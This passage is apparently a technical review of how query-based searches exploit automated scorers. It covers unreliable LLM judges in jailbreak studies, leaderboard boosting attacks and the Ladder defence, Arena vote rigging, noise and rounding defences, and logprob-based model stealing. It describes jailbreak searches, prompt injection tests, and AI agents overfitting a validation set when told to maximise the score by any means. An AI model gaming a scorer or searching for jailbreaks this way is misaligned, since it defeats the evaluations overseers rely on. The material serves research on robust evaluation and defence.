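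To correct for such errors, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In one example, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate among the attacks to the lowest. The correction is rough because it treats each reported success as a single flagged reply of average reliability. An attack that produced twenty flagged replies to the same request is more likely to have found at least one harmful reply than an attack that produced only one.

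The human labels suggest that StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had low precision. Before any labelling, it selected the replies it considered harmful. The paper counts 1,437 of the labelled replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but swaps their percentages. It also reports fewer replies at each step up the five-point harm scale, which fits the counts but not the percentages. If the counts are right, people agreed with only about 22% of StrongREJECT's harmful verdicts. This figure depends on the mix of attacks and models, so it isn't an estimate for attacks in general.

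Four other judges did little better than chance on a version of the data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a judge from the HarmBench project was right 45% of the time. Changing the threshold for a positive verdict wouldn't have solved the problem. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply from the same model higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

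These near-chance figures don't apply to all text, because the researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This excluded most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would classify correctly. The researchers also couldn't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT had missed. But a search returns only flagged replies, so the judge's accuracy on them determines whether the search's successes are real.

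The evidence is stronger for repeated sampling than for gradual improvement. Across the attacks, human readers rated the replies flagged by the first judge as no more harmful when they came from later in the search. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, even though one of the attacks, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's feedback to choose each change and so might be expected to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The researchers note that selecting only flagged replies may have hidden changes over time.

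Using several judges helps less than it might seem. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. When three of them misclassified a reply, the fourth was also much less accurate than usual. This fits the Arena-Hard-V2 result, where text optimised to fool one judge also fooled another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting a success. This works well when errors are independent. If each flagged reply had a 22% chance of being harmful, at least one of ten would be harmful 92% of the time. But if the judge misinterprets the request itself, it can make the same mistake on all ten replies, and only a human reader or a different kind of check will reveal it.

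The same problem affects some of the results on searching for jailbreaks. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped each jailbreak at the first flagged reply, so their query counts depend partly on the moderation filter's false alarm rate, which they didn't measure. Zhang, Ding and colleagues used two judges and a query limit a tenth as high, so false alarms had fewer chances to accumulate, though the judges may have made some of the same errors. Their prompt injection results are more reliable in this respect, because a program can check whether the agent called the forbidden function.

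## Leaderboards and the rule of reporting only real improvements

A scoring program that never makes a mistake can still reward luck if people can submit often enough. In a typical machine-learning competition, entrants predict labels for a set of examples. The organiser keeps the correct labels secret, scores every submission against them and shows each team's best score on a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses these scores to climb the leaderboard without any skill at the task, and a reporting rule that provably limits such attacks.

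### Climbing with random answers

In the boosting attack, each label is 0 or 1 and the attacker knows nothing about the examples. The attack has four steps:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels and note the scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than 50%.
3. For each example, choose the label that most of the kept lists contain.
4. Submit the result.

Suppose the organiser scores submissions on $n$ hidden labels. A list of random guesses gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 labels. The lists that score above 50% beat it by about $0.4/\sqrt n$ on average, or 0.6 points. Each of these lists therefore has a slightly better than even chance of being right about any given hidden label.

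A majority vote amplifies that edge. With $m$ kept lists, the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to $m$, while the random variation in the lead grows only as $\sqrt m$. The vote's edge is therefore about $\sqrt m$ times the edge of a single list, which makes it proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$. About half of the $k$ lists survive the second step, so while the gain is small,

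$$\text{apparent accuracy} \approx \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With 4,000 hidden labels, the final list would appear to be about 54% accurate after 100 submissions, 61% after 1,000 and 71% after 4,000. It would still be right only half the time on new examples, because the attacker has learned only about those 4,000 labels. Blum and Hardt stated the $\sqrt{k/n}$ result without a full proof, and Hardt (2017) fully proved it for up to $n$ submissions in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. Hardt's program also flips every answer in each list that scored below 50% and adds the flipped list to the vote, which would raise the apparent accuracy after 1,000 submissions to about 66%.

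Blum and Hardt tested the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. They reported scores to five decimal places, as the competition host Kaggle did at the time. The final list's leaderboard score moved further from the truth as the number of submissions grew, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted. Kaggle already used separate labels for its final ranking, which protects the prizes but leaves the public leaderboard open to the attack while the competition runs.

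### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder mechanism, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin $\eta$. The score here is the loss, the share of labels a submission gets wrong, so lower is better.

1. Start with a best loss of $R_0 = \infty$.
2. When submission $t$ arrives, calculate its loss $L_t$ on the hidden labels.
3. If $L_t < R_{t-1} - \eta$, round $L_t$ to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and make that the new best loss, $R_t$.
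4. Otherwise, leave the best loss unchanged, so $R_t = R_{t-1}$.
5. Show the participant $R_t$.

If the margin is 0.05 and the best loss is 0.30, submissions with losses of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.31 all get the answer 0.30. A loss of 0.24 gets the answer 0.25.

The boosting attack depends on knowing which random lists scored slightly better than average, and the Ladder hides nearly all of that information. Even without a margin, the $t$-th random list has only a $1/t$ chance of being the best so far, so 1,000 lists would set about 7.5 records on average. When Blum and Hardt changed their attack to use only the record-setting lists, the bias was no larger than they would expect from the luckiest of $k$ random lists, which is about 2.6 percentage points for 1,000 lists and 4,000 labels.

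### Counting what a participant can see

The proof that the Ladder works against every strategy uses a counting argument. A participant's next submission can depend on the hidden labels only through the answers so far. If few sequences of answers are possible, few submissions can result from them.

Every change lowers the best loss by at least $\eta$, so there can be at most about $1/\eta + 1$ changes. To write down the whole transcript, it is enough to list when each change happened and what the new value was. For $k$ submissions, Blum and Hardt showed that this takes at most

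$$B = \left(\frac1\eta + 2\right)\log_2\frac{4k}{\eta}$$

bits. With $\eta = 0.05$ and 1,000 submissions, $B$ is about 358 bits. A leaderboard that released every exact score on 4,000 labels could give any of 4,001 answers each time, or about 12 bits per submission and 12,000 in total.

For a submission fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its loss on $n$ hidden labels differs from its true loss by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. At most $2^B$ submissions can arise, so the chance that any of them is this misleading is at most

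$$2^{B+1}e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 12,000 bits and 4,000 labels, this bound is above 1 for every possible error, so it guarantees nothing. With 358 bits, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the reported best loss is within about 23 percentage points of the truth, including 5 points for the margin. That is still weak, since the boosting attack gains only about 11 points from 1,000 exact scores. The Ladder's advantage is that its bound grows slowly with the number of submissions. A million submissions would raise the 23-point limit to only about 27 points.

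With the best choice of margin, the Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Blum and Hardt also proved that no reporting rule can do better than about $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if participants choose all their submissions in advance. Hardt narrowed the gap in 2017 with the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise to both the comparison and the released score. Its error falls roughly as $n^{-0.4}$. Ignoring logarithms, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many labels with the Ladder, about 316 times with the Shaky Ladder, and 100 times at the theoretical limit.

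The noise is necessary for this improvement. Hardt proved that a rule can't beat $n^{-1/3}$ if its released scores are always close to the actual scores on the hidden labels. The proof uses an attacker who is sure of some labels, gets them wrong on purpose at first and then corrects a few at a time. Each correction brings the next submission closer to a record. When a submission sets a record, its released score also reveals how well the random guesses on the other labels did. The margin limits how often the attacker can do this. The paper leaves open whether any rule can reach $n^{-1/2}$.

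### A trial on real submissions

Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own. It accepts an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, then releases the score to the nearest $1/n$. They describe this test as a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder, which updates a team's public score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best, on 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. They used 3,600 labels for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten, the entries in places five to seven changed order on the public leaderboard, and those in places six and eight swapped in the final ranking. The differences between these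 entries weren't statistically significant.

The trial shows that the Ladder would have done little harm to this competition, but not whether it would have prevented overfitting, because hardly any had occurred. The teams had also chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's scores, and might have worked differently with less feedback.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested that by having AI agents based on Claude Opus build models for eight tasks, from classifying images to modelling language. Some agents saw exact scores on a validation set, while others learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. On data that no agent had seen, the agents given one-bit answers did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight tasks.

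This version of the Ladder has no margin and instead limits users to 50 submissions and seven improvements. Only about 14 million transcripts are possible by the seventh improvement, or about 24 bits. On the five classification tasks, the resulting guarantees limited the gap between validation and unseen data to between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, tight enough to distinguish the best models from earlier ones. The actual gaps were at most 1.9 points.

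Bertran and colleagues think benchmarks usually stay reliable under heavy reuse because good strategies are simple. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given a 32-token description of a strategy matched the original agent's result to within 5%. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, many overfitted, and fresh agents couldn't reproduce those gains even from 128-token descriptions.

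The agents' success with one-bit answers also shows a limit of the Ladder, which still tells participants whether a submission is better than the best so far, and hill climbing needs only that. The Ladder stops participants from profiting by chance from a finite set of labels, but not from finding out what the scoring rule rewards. If the scorer is an LLM judge that a constant answer can fool, the constant answer does score better, and the Ladder will report the improvement.

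### One participant with many accounts

The Ladder's guarantee covers one sequence of submissions with one best score. To build a full leaderboard, Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each team, assuming that nobody competes under several names. Every new account starts without a best score, so the Ladder always reports a score for its first submission. Against the version that sets its own margin, someone with 1,000 accounts could collect 1,000 exact scores and use them to carry out the boosting attack with no interference from the Ladder.

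A fixed margin of 0.05 would give some protection, because nearly all random lists would have a rounded loss of 0.50. But an attacker who already knew 5% of the labels could bring the average loss to 0.475, halfway between the rounded values 0.45 and 0.50. Each account's score would then show whether its list was better or worse than average, which is enough information for the attack to work.

As an alternative, Blum and Hardt propose one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard. The organiser tests every new submission against these Ladders in descending order to find its place. This doesn't require knowing who is behind each account.

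### Leaderboards with many winners

The Ladder also relies on records being rare, but they are more common when a leaderboard has many criteria. A language model that isn't the best overall can still be the best at coding, or under some weighting of coding and translation. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that let users choose any weighting. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needed for accurate best scores grows only as $\log k$. But if the number of criteria also grows in proportion to $\log k$, the test set has to grow as $\sqrt k$, as it would if the leaderboard had to score every submission accurately. It has to grow this fast even if the leaderboard names only the winner under each weighting.

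An experiment adapted the boosting attack to archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that randomly assigned each question to one of two real models. The final router sent each question to the model chosen by most of the routers that had done well. Under one reporting rule, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a record. Under the other, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions.

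| Benchmark | Submissions | False winner, overall records only | False winner, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions. Reporting only record scores often failed too, but that rule accepted any improvement, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8.4% with overall scores and to 66.8% with task scores.

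They also designed a Frontier Ladder, which releases a submission's task scores, with added noise, only if the submission clearly beats everything released so far under at least one weighting of the tasks. Its guarantee still requires a test set whose size grows rapidly with the number of criteria. The experiments used deliberate attacks on archived data, so they don't show how often ordinary development produces false winners.

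### Luck and private testing on public rankings

Luck affects real leaderboards even without an attack. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks. They estimated that the 79.2% score of its two tied leaders was 0.9 points too high, because choosing the highest of 173 scores favours models that were lucky with the tasks. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A Ladder with a margin of that size would have delayed reporting some of them until the combined gains reached the margin.

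Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by user votes rather than against a fixed set of hidden labels. Users enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, which gives some idea of how much developers value a good position.

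Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena let some developers test many variants and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test of how much luck could contribute, in which the same model was entered twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so this gap is unsurprising. With that margin, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulation of this effect is harder to use because the reported gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

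LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that this selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. That is true of gains from luck. If the private votes end up as a tenth of the total, a 20-point gain from luck shrinks to about two points. But a variant that voters really prefer keeps its advantage. LMArena sees no problem with that, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing".

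This defence is weaker if the public gets a different model from the one voters preferred. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. By April 2026, Arena required developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release was identical to the one they would release. It also removed a model from the leaderboard if it wasn't publicly available within two weeks of the score's release.

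A Ladder could hide small differences between variants that a developer entered under one name, but private variants with separate scores work like separate accounts. It also wouldn't show whether the winning variant is better in general or only better at pleasing Arena's voters, or whether the developer had released something other than that variant.

Developers can also benefit from luck without private testing, by publishing several near-identical models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that such clones improve a developer's chance of coming first if the developer already has a realistic but uncertain chance. Each clone gets its own votes and so another chance to be lucky. Small amounts of luck matter because the models are close. When the paper was written, the top model won only 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place, a gap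 of about 56 points.

Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes put those models in a different order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. A developer with two clones must say in advance which is better, so it can't wait to see which one scores higher by chance. Hays and colleagues proved that the most a developer can gain from clones shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt s$, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair of models. Like the Ladder with one instance per team, the method requires knowing which entries belong to the same developer.

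### When the votes are the target

The Ladder assumes the hidden labels are correct, but on Arena voters help create them. A voter who can tell which model wrote each reply can vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports identifying the model behind a reply with over 95% accuracy, and estimates that about a thousand votes would change the ranking if Arena had no protection against bots. Votes on other models' replies can also help the favourite, because a model rises when its rivals' scores fall. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used this effect in simulations on about 1.7 million past votes and improved rankings with only hundreds of new votes.

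Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, compared three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models.

| Manipulation | Limit | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Adding copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Choosing prompts that suit the favoured model | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | both limits | 45 places |

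Adding copies works if the copied model usually beats the favoured model's rivals but loses to the favoured model. Choosing prompts doesn't require dishonest votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added votes on Hungarian prompts, on which it did well. These are the largest effects, and most models moved much less. With copies and chosen prompts together, only nine models rose by more than ten places.

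The Ladder would not address any of these manipulations, which change the votes, the mix of prompts or the field of competitors. A large enough change would exceed any margin and count as a real improvement. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to different groups of prompts, and giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. With the second change, the largest rise caused by adding copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

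It is unclear how many votes an attacker would need on the real leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues found that a rise of two or three places took up to 2% of all votes, and that this number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same rise could take up to 100,000. The earlier studies, which used different data and methods, found that hundreds of votes or a thousand were enough. All three studies simulated attacks using past votes, and for ethical reasons Fleisig and colleagues did not test theirs on the live rankings.

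## Rounding, adding noise and withholding scores

The Ladder protects a leaderboard by giving most submissions no new score. Shopping assistants, judges and chatbots have to answer every query, so their providers can only make each answer less informative. A provider can rescale its scores, round them, withhold some or add noise. Unless the provider can tell attackers from honest users, both get the altered answers.

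### Rescaling and rounding

Rescaling the scores with an increasing function barely slows a search on its own, because the scores stay in the same order and hill climbing keeps and rejects the same changes as before. The attacker only loses information about the size of each gain, which matters mainly when searching for one edit that works on average across many requests.

Rescaling scores in a way that sometimes reverses their order can mislead an attacker's search. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a defence for image classifiers. An attacker tries to shrink the margin, which is the top label's lead over the runner-up, until another label overtakes it. The defence divides the margin into bands six points wide and reverses the order inside each band. In the lowest band, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 1 appears as 5,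 so an attacker who is making progress sees the margin grow. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, one classifier with this defence still labelled 80.59% of images correctly under an attack with 2,500 queries, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence.

Large changes in the true margin still show in the published one. If the true margin falls from 13 to 7 to 1, the published margin falls from 17 to 11 to 5. An attacker who worked out the bands could also do the opposite of what the scores suggest, so Chen and colleagues added a smoother version, which they say confuses such attackers too. The defence hardly changes the labels, so it gives little protection against label-only attacks, though these usually need far more queries. A ranker can't use this method because the order is what its users want.

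Rounding hides small gains by turning them into ties. Suppose a judge rounds its scores to whole numbers and an edit raises the unrounded score by 0.1. The published score changes only if the text was within 0.1 of the next rounding boundary, which happens about one time in ten. An edit that adds a full point always changes the published score. An attacker can therefore try larger rewrites, or first bring the text close to a boundary, where even a small improvement raises the published score by a whole point. Label-only attacks on image classifiers similarly stay near the boundary between two labels.

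Rounding also hides small differences from honest users, since hidden scores of 6.6 and 7.4 both become 7. If the service still lists tied candidates in order of their hidden scores, an attacker can tell which scored higher.

*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) found that rounding gave no protection. When a classifier's outputs were cut from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2, two score-based attacks still succeeded at least 94.5% of the time. The 2-bit result is puzzling because a typical probe on CIFAR-10 changed the target label's probability by only 0.0002. With four evenly spaced levels, roughly one probe in a thousand would have changed the output, so the attacks could hardly have worked unless the levels were much closer together among small probabilities. Coarse scores can hinder an attack, however, as Qwen's coarse ratings of its own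 confidence gave the attacker almost no information to guide the attack.

### Withholding part of the answer

A system that returns only the winner of eight candidates hides the order of the other seven. An attacker who wrote all eight can recover it by removing the winner and asking again. Seven queries give the full order, and their ceilings add up to exactly the 15.3 bits of a full ranking:

$$\log_2 8 + \log_2 7 + \dots + \log_2 2 = \log_2 8!$$

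Returning only the winner therefore multiplies this attacker's queries by at most seven. It is a much stronger defence against a seller who controls one listing and can't remove the rivals.

Attackers can also recover withheld scores using other features of the same interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) using logit bias, a setting that makes chosen word fragments more or less likely. If an attacker raises the bias on one fragment until the model outputs it, the amount needed shows how far that fragment's score was below the highest. Their best method without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the interface returned the top five log-probabilities.

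Even without logit bias, an attacker can estimate a word's probability by sampling many replies to the same prompt and counting how often the word appears. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) proposes altering the token scores that an interface returns, but acknowledges that attackers could get round this by sampling. Estimating a probability of 30% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,100 samples. The method is slow and works less well for rare words, which may not appear at all.

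### What noise costs an attacker

Suppose each comparison is right with probability $0.5 + \delta$ and the errors are independent. If an attacker repeats the comparison $k$ times and follows the majority, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong verdict to $e^{-2k\delta^2}$. To bring that below $\alpha$, it is enough to take

$$k = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}.$$

This formula gives enough repeats to guarantee the result, but the attacker usually needs fewer. The table compares that number with the number a majority vote actually needs for a 5% error rate, and with the average for an attacker who stops as soon as one answer is far enough ahead.

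| Each comparison is right | Repeats by the formula | Majority vote | Stopping early, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 24 | 9 | 6 |
| 60% | 150 | 67 | 37 |
| 55% | 600 | 270 | 136 |
| 51% | 15,000 | 6,800 | 3,300 |

A provider that used the formula to set a query limit would overestimate the number of queries an attacker needs about fourfold. The attacker also needs relatively few extra queries to be more certain. At 60% accuracy, cutting the error from 5% to 1% raises the formula's figure only from 150 to 230.

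Adding noise to scores hinders attackers most when they make small changes. Suppose a judge scores texts out of ten and the provider adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.28 to each score. The noisy scores put two texts in the right order 60% of the time if their true scores differ by 0.1, 90% of the time if they differ by 0.5, and 99% of the time if they differ by a full point. An honest user comparing clearly different texts would hardly notice the noise, while an attacker changing one word at a time would need to score each version many times to tell whether the change helped. But an attacker who rewrites whole paragraphs gets comparisons almost as reliable as the honest user's.

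Once the scores are noisy, returning comparisons instead of scores adds little protection. In this example, when two texts' scores differ by 0.1, the attacker can find out which is higher by averaging about 42 scores of each text or by repeating the comparison 67 times.

An honest user of a reward model may be a developer who generates eight responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the noise is as large as the normal spread of true scores, the developer keeps about 71% of the improvement that exact scores would give. By the formula, an attacker testing edits that raise the true score by a tenth of that spread would need about 1,900 repeats per edit. But an attacker who generates eight very different texts and keeps the highest-scoring one loses only about 29% of the improvement, the same as the developer.

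### Noise that stays the same for each input

All these repeat counts apply only if the provider adds fresh noise to every query's score. A provider can instead compute the noise from the input, so that the same text always gets the same altered score and repeating the query reveals nothing new.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, tested both kinds of noise against attackers who copy a model by training another on its scores. With fresh noise on an image classifier, the copy was 50.0% accurate when the attacker asked about each image once. Averaging 16 answers per image raised this to 60.4%, almost the 60.5% possible without noise. With fixed noise, 16 repeats gave only 50.3%.

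Small rewordings weaken this protection, because each new wording gets its own noise. If $M$ rewordings have nearly the same true score, averaging their noisy scores divides the noise variance by $M$, just as repeating a query does when the noise is fresh each time. Rewording also changes the true score slightly, and if this variation is as large as the noise, the attacker needs twice as many queries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can average out the noise this way.

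Fixed noise can help an attacker if the system acts on the noisy score. A seller could try 1,000 harmless rewordings of a product description and keep the one with the highest score, which would gain about 3.2 standard deviations of noise on average. The description would keep that advantage each time it was scored, whereas fresh noise would remove it at the next query. A provider can avoid this by adding noise only to the score it displays and using the exact score for decisions, but this doesn't work for a ranker because the displayed order is itself the decision.

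*CREDIT* (2026) argues that fresh noise can still help against model copying. With a fixed query budget, an attacker who repeats queries to average out the noise sends fewer distinct ones and ends up with a worse copy. This argument doesn't extend to an attacker searching for one good input, who needs precise answers about a few similar texts rather than broad coverage.

### What image classifiers showed

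In early tests, small amounts of noise looked extremely effective. Aithal and Li added noise to the probabilities that classifiers returned. On ImageNet, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 cut the success rate of the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues from 100% to 20%, and noise of 0.01 cut it to 2%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. A typical probe changed the target label's probability by only 0.00000005, so the smaller noise was 2,000 times as large as that change. Averaging out that noise would have taken about 22 million repeats per probe.

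The label-only version of the attack was less sensitive to noise. Noise of 0.0001 lowered its success rate only from 90% to 85%, though noise of 0.01 lowered it to 21%.

However, Aithal and Li ran the attacks at their default settings, and an attacker who expects noise can take larger steps. Qin, Fan and colleagues made this objection to earlier work that added noise to the input image, in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021), part of that earlier work, had reported that a small amount could neutralise most query-based attacks. When Qin and colleagues made the attacker's steps as large as the noise, one attack on CIFAR-10 almost never failed. Steps can't grow indefinitely, because very large ones give a poor estimate of the best direction.

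Qin and colleagues then tuned each attack's step size and number of repeats to suit the defence, with a standard limit of 10,000 queries. The table shows their results for the Square attack, the random search that Zhang, Ding and colleagues later combined with a model's own comparisons.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Attack fails | ImageNet accuracy | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
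| Noise | 93.6% | 11.6% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Noise, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 92.4% | 37.8% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| Training on attacked images | 89.5% | 49.9% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Training on attacked images, plus noise | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowered accuracy for honest users by two or three percentage points and stopped only about one attack in ten. It helped more on models already trained to resist altered images, but that training reduced accuracy much more than the noise did, especially on ImageNet.

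On another CIFAR-10 classifier, averaging ten answers per step cut the Square attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%, even though the repeats counted toward the same limit of 10,000 queries. Some other attacks did slightly worse with repeats because they could take fewer steps.

A more recent defence avoids any loss of accuracy by never changing the top label. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) altered the other probabilities to mislead anyone training a copy. Copies lost between 13.3 and 29.6 percentage points of accuracy on three image collections. But copies trained on the labels alone were unaffected and did better than those trained on the altered probabilities, so a sensible attacker would ignore the probabilities. Ullah and Khojasteh treat the defence as harmless to users, which is true only for those who don't rely on the probabilities to judge the classifier's confidence.

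### Tests on language models

Wang and colleagues also added noise to the scores that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave each answer option in multiple-choice questions. The attacker submitted 12,042 questions and used the scores to train three smaller Qwen models. The table shows how accurate the noisy model remained and how many percentage points each smaller model gained from copying it.

| Share of accuracy kept | Accuracy of the noisy model | Gain, 0.5 billion | Gain, 1.5 billion | Gain, 3 billion |
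|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no noise) | 72.0% | 7.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 68.2% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 85% | 61.2% | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 53.1% | 2.3 | −0.4 | −1.3 |

Mild noise made little difference to the two larger copies. The noise that eliminated their gains also lowered the user's accuracy by almost 19 percentage points. Wang and colleagues would therefore add it only for accounts that a detector has flagged, so the harm to honest users depends on how often the detector flags them by mistake. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 2,000 questions.

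The experiment measures how well noise prevents copying, not how well it stops someone from searching for a jailbreak or a flattering product description. The two are connected because an attacker with a good copy can search on it without limit.

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the results. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences for language models, found that SmoothLLM improved protection by only 3.8 percentage points, lowered three measures of usefulness on harmless tasks by 2.8, 5.9 and 9.7 points, and was the slowest defence in the comparison. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a different defence, notes that attacks adapted to SmoothLLM and to filters for unusual text have success rates mostly above 95%.

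Judges that write out their reasoning often give noisy scores already, because the model samples its words at random. The noise differs with each query, so attackers can average it out, and so can honest users who want a more reliable score.

### What providers' interfaces return

According to OpenAI's changelog, developers can use its latest models as of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, through both of its main interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions. But the models may not return log-probabilities. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for Chat Completions, says that the available settings vary by model, especially among newer reasoning models. GPT-6 models don't return log-probabilities when they reason, and the same may well be true of GPT-6.2.

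The restriction predates GPT-6. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another post, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the 20 most likely word fragments at each step worked on an older model, GPT-4.1 nano.

The evidence that newer Gemini models and Claude return no log-probabilities comes from outsiders, not from the providers' own descriptions of their interfaces in late 2026. Zhang and colleagues described Claude's text-only interface in 2025 as a deliberate choice to limit what it exposes. The evidence also doesn't show how much of a model's reasoning users can see. Reasoning text may matter more than log-probabilities, since attacks needed fewer queries with it in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests. Even when log-probabilities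 are withheld, users can still ask for ratings and comparisons in ordinary text.

At least one set of restrictions followed directly from an attack. Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities and logit bias to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested forbidding the two features in the same query, which would have made their attack about ten times as expensive, or removing logit bias. Removing it would take away a tool developers use to control what a model writes. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped users from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt, which had let them see log-probabilities for the prompt's own words.

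It is less clear that an attack led OpenAI to withhold log-probabilities from reasoning models. In a forum discussion, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user traces the change to o1-preview and guesses that the company wanted to hide details of how it generates text. Honest users lost a way to measure a model's confidence, and one developer in the same discussion asked whether log-probabilities would return or whether there was an alternative. Asking the model to state its confidence is the obvious substitute, but a much coarser one.

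## Detecting the search and refusing to help it

Rounding answers or adding noise to them makes them worse for everyone. A provider can instead keep its answers exact and watch for searches, which usually produce a recognizable pattern of queries. The kettle seller submitted nearly the same description five times in a row, changing one thing each time. Each submission looked like ordinary editing, so the provider would have to look at the whole sequence to suspect a search.

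### Measuring how close the queries are

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into a defence for image classifiers. Their detector keeps a record for each account and handles every query as follows:

1. Convert the picture into a fingerprint of 256 numbers. A small neural network does this, trained so that a rotated or brightened copy gets almost the same fingerprint as the original.
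2. Measure the distance from this fingerprint to those already on record, and average the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, flag the query, clear the record and close the account, either at once or after a random delay.
4. Otherwise, add the fingerprint to the record.

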